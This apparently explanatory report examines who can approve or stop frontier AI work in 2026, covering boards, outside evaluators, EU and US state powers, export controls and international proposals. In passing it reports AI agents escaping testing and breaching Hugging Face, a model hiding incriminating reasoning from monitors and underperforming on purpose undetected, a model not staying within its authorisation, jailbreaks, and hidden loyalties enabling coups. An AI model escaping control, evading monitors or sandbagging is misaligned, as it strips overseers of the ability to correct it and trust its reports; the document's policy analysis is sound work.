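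OpenAI had good evidence for the Critical rating. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. Astra found and used two more, previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

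The release is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed the rule in its 2025 framework or changed it. The rule required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when it had already said that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company paused some work, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and resumed a large training run four days before it announced the rating. On 1 September it listed its new safeguards and declared them sufficient, but didn't state the standard they had to meet.

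The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol attacked them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to the model's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI would have done better to say so before the launch.

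OpenAI admitted one serious drawback on the day of release. OpenAI's developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could escape detection.

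OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for company control. No law required it, and the company gave up a planned launch. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what it had done. But customers don't want a model with these faults, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, too.

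The announcements attribute the decisions to the companies, and sometimes quote an executive explaining the reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), for example, quotes the research vice president Amelia Glaese on what Astra could do. *Path to Astra* does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Both may well have taken part, but the public can't tell whether anyone argued against the release.

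OpenAI gave more detail on its procedure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. Staff must also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The review before internal use is an improvement, but it comes too late to prevent an incident like July's, which happened during research-stage testing. At that stage OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. The wording on oversight is loose, since the advisory group and the board's committee "may" review and oversee the decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra was still on hold.

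The companies stopped work several times in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. In each publicly known case, management itself chose to stop, so these cases don't show what would happen if management wanted to go ahead and a board, committee or trust refused.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't judge these decisions without seeing what the company sees. Amodei's September essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company computers, desks, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague. The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture, according to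 NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

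Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

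None of these rights allows an evaluator to stop a training run or a release. In Fama and Jensen's terms, METR monitors but does not ratify. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank doesn't choose them. METR can warn the public, which may be enough if customers or governments act on the warning in time.

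Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few to audit a frontier laboratory. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents and would leave some things unexamined. He still prefers the arrangement to none, and will judge it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

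Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it also chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has a business partnership. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic apparently gave way on much of this during the talks. OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's idea, but in mid-October UA.News still reported only the promise.

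METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and quick publication. Private interviews would help with the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023, because an engineer may tell an outsider about a danger that she would hesitate to put in a report to her manager.

### Approving research that an AI has led

Boards and evaluators need people who understand the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the figure is a rough guide, but even half that growth would be very fast.

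Aghion and Tirole's model illustrates how a larger number of proposals could affect an approver. In the earlier example, a board understood one proposal in five and relied on management's recommendation for 72% of all proposals. Suppose that AI systems produce five times as many proposals and the board still has time to investigate the same number. The board then understands only one in 25 and, if management remains as well informed as before, relies on management's recommendation for 86%. In reality management may understand less too, in which case it will be passing on the recommendation of an AI system that neither group has checked.

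OpenAI already uses AI to monitor its models. Its software looks for suspicious patterns inside a model, other models review the reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read the full record before deciding whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, although the engineers who built the system knew about that attack.

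Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. An agency usually knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it may drift from its original purpose. Legislatures and courts have nevertheless found ways to use agencies without giving them a free hand. Caputo draws several lessons for AI:

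- People should delegate a specific task and state a clear principle for carrying it out. Some decisions, such as critical risk thresholds, may be too important to hand over without close human direction.
- The system should follow a set procedure, consider all the evidence and give its true reasons. A judge can check this even when she can't judge the technical result.
- People whom a decision affects should have a chance to comment, and the system should have to answer them.

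In one of his examples, an AI system could research and propose the thresholds at which a company carries out a full safety evaluation, while an accountable person keeps the final decision. He would also let AI suggest how to divide a limited testing budget, with a person approving any large shift.

The duty to give reasons is the weak point. Courts can punish officials who lie, and can check their reasons against documents and witnesses. An AI system's written reasoning may be the main evidence of why it acted, and Astra's greater control over its chain of thought makes that evidence less reliable. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal workings well enough to understand it better than anyone can understand a human agency. If they do, delegation will be much safer than it would be today.

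Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is more pessimistic about systems far more capable than people. He argues that delegation works when whoever delegates can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. Ordinary institutions have several checks, so one can catch what another misses. With a superintelligent agent, these checks would weaken together because they all depend on people being able to follow what it is doing. Rost also points out that superior knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to govern.

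His argument concerns a system that doesn't exist yet. People can still check much of what current models do, given enough time. This suggests limiting AI-led research to the pace at which people can check it, which would give an approver a reason to refuse work that looks promising but is moving too fast to review.

### Selling shares to the world

Even a well-informed company board would answer to a small group. Bostrom proposed widening that group in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The companies would still have to obey their home country's laws, and states could add international agreements. Bostrom compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, a joint laboratory like CERN, and Intelsat, the international consortium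 that ran early communications satellites. He suggests that his scheme may be fairer than a national monopoly and easier to set up quickly than a new world body, though he doesn't claim it is ideal.

The main attraction is that a rival country with a stake in the leading developer benefits if that developer succeeds, so it has less reason to race or to sabotage the project. In the racing model, this would reduce enmity and so allow the leader to take more precautions. Company law and stock markets already exist, which saves years of negotiation.

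Wide ownership might also make shareholders more cautious. If a risky release would double a company's value, a founder with $10 billion in shares would gain $10 billion and someone with $1,000 in shares would gain $1,000, but both could die if it goes wrong. However, small shareholders have little reason to study a safety case before voting, and investment funds would probably cast many of their votes for them.

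The strongest objection is that richer people can buy more shares, while the danger falls on everyone. The World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the richest tenth of adults owned 76% of the world's wealth and the poorest half only 2%. If people bought AI shares in the same proportions and each share carried a vote, the poorest half would have only 2% of the votes. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but poor countries couldn't buy many. Anyone who takes the affected-interests principle seriously would want to separate voting power from wealth.

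The proposal is also hard to combine with OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust, which exist to limit what investors can decide. Giving new shareholders real voting power would take some power away from those bodies. Without it, the world would get a share of the profits but no say in the risk. That share could still be worth having if the company's home government respects it, but a government that came to see AGI as a military asset could restrict foreign owners or take over the company.

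## State control: blocking powers, licences and national projects

A government that can take over an AI company can also give it orders and, unlike a board or auditor, punish people who disobey. An elected government also answers to at least some of the people at risk. But governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI, and they usually know less about a model than the company that built it. The table lists forms of state control from weakest to strongest.

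| Form of control | Who proposes | Who ratifies | What a refusal does | Examples in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developer | Developer | The state can't refuse, but can fine a company that hides or misstates facts | California; New York from January 2027 |
| Audit | Developer | Developer, after an outside check | A bad report warns the board or the public | White House accord (voluntary) |
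| Power to block or recall | Developer | Developer, unless the state objects | The model stays off the market or leaves it | European Union; US export controls (disputed) |
| Licence before training | Developer | Regulator | Training can't lawfully begin | None for frontier models |
| State-run project | The project's own staff | Officials, or a board set up by law | The project stops, but others may continue | None publicly known |

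Moving from blocking powers to licensing reverses what happens when the regulator does nothing. Suppose developers finish ten models in a year and an agency has enough staff to examine three. If the agency can only block models, the other seven are released unexamined. If every model needs a licence before release, the other seven wait. Waiting is the safer default when a model might cause a catastrophe, which favours licensing, but a licensing agency that falls behind also delays harmless models.

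Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI above some level of capability. No government requires a licence to train such AI. China comes closest to licensing releases. For many chatbots, companies there must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering them to the public, though these rules are mainly about political content.

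### Europe and the American states

The European Commission has the clearest power to block a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

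The developer still proposes and approves its own release, and the Commission has to find grounds to overrule it. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has little say over training, or over internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A withdrawal order removes a model only from Europe, so Europeans would still be exposed to whatever it did elsewhere.

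American states have less power over releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which European law largely doesn't cover.

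California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This gives the companies' promises some legal force. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state can hold Anthropic or OpenAI only to their current frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a similar ban. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the California,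 New York and Illinois laws as transparency laws. These laws may not last, because an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The dispute over Mythos

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the US government of plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it didn't require particular tests or reports of particular abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

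His administration took more interest in frontier models after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who got access to Mythos and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. He also believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic wanted to give Germany access but the US government was preventing it. If so, Anthropic seems to have complied without a formal order. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce's action in June was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

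Each side had a reasonable claim. Commerce runs CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which had agreements to test the main developers' models before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about hacking, and Senator Mark Warner wants it to lead the evaluations, according to another firm, King & Spalding. Both also have a conflict of interest. Commerce promotes American business, while the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit from a software flaw that defenders want to fix.

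On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models. It gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The officials also had to design a way for companies to submit such models voluntarily. The government could have access to the models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

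A May draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after his former adviser David Sacks and others in the industry called him. PBS quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the final order requires no licence or clearance. The order therefore gives officials an early look at a dangerous model but no power to block its release. Its tests also cover only hacking, although a model can be dangerous in other ways.

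### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government found another way to refuse. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

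Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

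Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. The objection is fair, but in making it Anthropic also conceded that nobody can fully secure a released model. A regulator therefore has to judge how much harm a jailbreak would make possible, and Commerce never said publicly how much would justify a recall.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that this letter cited:

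- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

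Neither provision establishes that using a model is an export. A user receives answers, not the model's weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers, which Anthropic itself has complained about. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the export rules let companies show foreigners in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert can work backwards from it to the original code. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration repealed it in May 2025.

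The way Commerce made the decision also worried members of Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to. Applications for export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also refused to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. He said the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call.

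Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick for the evidence. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. These are ordinary questions about a recall, and a law giving the government power to order one would normally settle them in advance.

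Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, among other conditions. But Commerce kept the power it had claimed. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June executive order. A company that declines the voluntary review therefore risks receiving a private letter that isn't based on any published standard.

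The power to suspend a model quickly is useful in an emergency, and a mistaken suspension is much easier to undo than a mistaken release. But according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's main complaint is that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. The power also has gaps, since export controls don't obviously reach a training run inside the United States or a dangerous model that only American staff use.

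### The September accord and the December deadlines

Kessler told the same hearing that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and the administration has mostly preferred agreements with companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by Trump and the leaders of six companies, asks each developer for four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as internal monitoring of models, a team that checks whether the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is a form of audit that creates no legal duties, and the companies still approve their own releases.

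Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

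The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, so to punish a company the task force would probably need another agency's powers, such as those Commerce claimed in June.

On 3 December the task force met the companies and set dates for parts of the accord, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026):

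| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and "aim" for a first compliance review by an independent board committee |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since the public can see whether a company has announced an auditor. But they are no more binding than the accord itself. Each company hires its own auditor, a month before the minimum standards the auditor would test are due. The White House didn't say what would happen if an auditor found a model unsafe.

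Only Congress could turn these promises into lasting federal duties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lieu argues in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) that models get better at escaping their controls as they become more capable. He adds that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a felony.

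The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets on 3 January 2027, so it has not yet voted on anything. Any bill the old Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again. Members of both parties supported the House letter and the AI Kill Switch Act, but that support is better evidence of the outgoing members' views than of what the new Congress will do.

### Testing AI like aircraft

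Amodei asked the government to take the power to block models a few days before it suspended Fable 5. His June essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers.

Amodei would require outside testing of every model above a threshold of computing power. The testers would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political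 favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Until then Anthropic had focused on measures like transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed costs without making anyone safer. He thinks the hacking ability of Mythos Preview changed this. The June suspension was an exercise of something like the power he wanted, but without the safeguards, and Rozenshtein presumes it wasn't what Amodei had in mind.

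The FAA's record also shows how a regulator with formal authority can lose much of its real authority to a company that holds the information. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about a new flight control system. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did, which suggests that it helps to have more than one regulator able to block a product.

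AI testers would face a worse shortage of expertise. Mowshowitz described CAISI in May as a $15 million pilot programme, a tiny budget compared with what a leading developer spends on one model. AI can also endanger the public before deployment, while an aircraft usually doesn't do so before it flies. The blocking power Amodei proposes applies only to deployment, so it would come too late for a model that escaped during training or internal testing. He accepts that stricter rules may be necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

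Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Testing does favour large companies, because much of its cost is the same for everyone. If a test cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the price of a $500 million training run and 50% to that of a $10 million run. A high enough computing threshold would exempt small developers, but if it stays the same while computing gets cheaper, it will gradually cover more of them.

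The critics have a stronger point about open weights. Because a regulator could not reverse a release of weights, it would have to be much stricter with developers who publish them. The stricter rules would apply to Anthropic's open competitors but not to Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights.

That doesn't make the rule wrong. Releasing weights does carry more risk because they are hard to recall, and the rule would also apply to Anthropic's own models. A developer that delays a launch alone loses customers, so a common rule is probably the only way to let every developer be cautious without losing business to competitors. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to let people outside the leading companies set the threshold and choose the testers, and to publish the reasons for every refusal.

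### The case for one national project

A government could also build AGI itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essays *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to work closely with AI companies, perhaps as the Defense Department does with weapons manufacturers, but not necessarily to nationalise them.

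Aschenbrenner thought it unacceptable for a start-up's chief executive to command a superintelligence, which might be decisive in a war. A government, by contrast, has a chain of command, laws and courts. He also thought companies could not stop Chinese spies from stealing their weights, which would wipe out any lead. Hastings-Woodhouse, citing a RAND report, similarly says that protecting weights from the most capable states may be impossible without the government's help. Aschenbrenner argued that a secure lead would give the national project time to solve safety problems during the dangerous last stage.

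A single project would end the race between American companies. One set of rules on when to pause would then be enough, because no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them. The racing model partly supports this. If every team's capability is public and enmity is 0.5, going from five teams to two lowers the average chance of disaster from 45% to 23%. But if the merger turned a commercial race into one between two hostile states and raised enmity to 1, the chance would be 42%, almost as high as with five teams. A programme whose stated purpose is to race would probably raise enmity.

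The government might not need to nationalise any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to direct so much computing power to the project that no company could train a competing model. She notes that lawyers disagree about whether he could do this without Congress or the courts.

### A board that could refuse the government

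Hastings-Woodhouse's design for such a project would make it hard to start dangerous work and easy to stop it. The safety board would get its authority from an act of Congress. It could approve minor decisions, such as a new way of testing models, by simple majority. It would need a supermajority before the project could train a larger model, start using it internally, give it wider permissions or resume training after a pause.

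The Manhattan Project had no such body. Four physicists advised its Interim Committee in 1945, but they weren't full members and the committee didn't have to take their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Her proposed body would have more power than that board, which can only make recommendations.

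If a five-member board required a supermajority of four votes instead of three, it would approve bad projects much less often but refuse good ones more often, as in the earlier example of five voters. The members would all depend on the same technical staff for evidence, so they might well make the same mistake. The project might also have trouble finding qualified board members. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

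The rule for minor decisions also has a weakness. A new test is easy to reverse, but it can determine whether a model passes, so a bare majority could influence every later vote by weakening the tests. Loosening a test probably needs a supermajority too.

Any member of the technical staff could immediately stop a training run. The order would go through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the stop to the safety teams, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people and finally the board. Toyota similarly lets its factory workers stop the production line. Some stops would be mistakes or even sabotage, but a mistaken pause of an hour would do little harm.

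The president could order a halt too. It would be harder if the president wanted to continue after the board had refused. Jensen and Meckling's definition of a decision right depends on the state being willing to enforce that right, and the board would need its refusal enforced against the head of the executive branch. Courts and Congress could help if they learned about the refusal in time. A president could also try to replace the members who had voted no. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as another model for her board.

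### A government nobody can check

Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concluded in 2024 that it would be a mistake for Western countries to have only one AGI project. They were unsure whether a single project would reduce racing. They were also unsure whether it would improve security, because it would be easier to guard but more tempting to attack. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, since several projects can check one another and people can turn to another supplier if one abuses its position.

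Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme case. Whoever runs the first AGI project decides what its systems obey. If those systems quickly produced superintelligence, the project might be able to raise an automated army, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. It would then be a world government in practice, though nobody had chosen it to govern. This outcome would require a very fast, long and concentrated burst of progress, and Forethought presents it only as a possibility worth taking seriously.

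A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government has an army and can take the company over. Nobody inside the country could take over a government project that way. Other countries might threaten war or withhold the equipment for making chips, but those are dangerous remedies. Forethought still prefers government leadership to private control if a world government might result, because companies have no experience of governing people. It proposes sharing the project among several democracies under a temporary agreement, so that one could object if another became authoritarian.

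A project could also threaten its own country's democracy without dominating the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a long-standing obstacle to seizing power, the need for other people's help. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Amodei raises the same worry in his June essay, noting that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to refuse an unlawful order.

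Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways a small group could do without such people. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a hidden loyalty, which those models might pass on when they help build their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack opponents or design weapons that nobody else can match.

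Companies could do some of these things too, and government inspectors might catch them. A single government project is more dangerous because it would combine the most capable AI with an army and a police force, under laws that let officials keep it secret. The paper recommends outside audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and access to powerful AI for more than one part of government, so that a legislature or court isn't helpless against the executive.

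Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside her design. Her board would, as far as possible, judge only technical safety, not how the government uses the model. It could therefore approve a model that passed every safety test but obeyed only the president.

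## International control: agencies, treaties and deterrence

A national safety board can block only its own country's projects. If the United States forbids a dangerous training run, China or France may still allow one, and the same people will be at risk. The unilateralist's curse and the pressure to race therefore apply to governments as well as companies. An international decision could deal with both problems, but states would first have to agree on who makes it and let someone check that they obey it.

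### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed such an arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a senior public official, reported in March. Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive for a bomb. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and to run the dangerous plants itself. No country could then lawfully have its own enrichment plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

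According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a version of it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, quoted by Williams (2005), he told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the agreement. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working.

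Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban and destroy atomic bombs first, set up controls afterwards, and keep the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. Giving up the veto was also a much larger sacrifice for the Soviet Union, because the United States and its allies could usually outvote it.

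The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. According to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957.

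Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The American government, for example, tested two more bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that people in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to cities. AI has so far done nothing comparable, though the break-ins of 2026 alarmed legislators.

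In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI cites the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. It calls the sacrifice in arms control largely symbolic. That seems wrong for 1946, when the United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly and the Soviet Union its chance to end it. Governments that expect AGI to decide future wars would feel they were giving up just as much.

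### Inspectors and chips

Later proposals for AI differ mainly in who would decide and by what vote.

| Design | Who decides | By what vote | What makes a refusal effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency, like the IAEA | A board of states | One vote each, usually a simple majority | The Security Council, where five states have a veto |
| Chip bargain | States that export chips | None; each exporter can refuse | The buyer's need for chips |
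| Joint project, like CERN | Member states | One vote each | Control of the project's money and machines |
| Joint project, like Intelsat | Members, through a board | Weighted by use, with a cap | Control of the project's money and machines |
| Treaty with a ceiling | The states that sign | Each state chooses whether to join | Inspections, then action against violators |
| Deterrence | Any state able to sabotage the project | None; one state is enough | Fear of attack |

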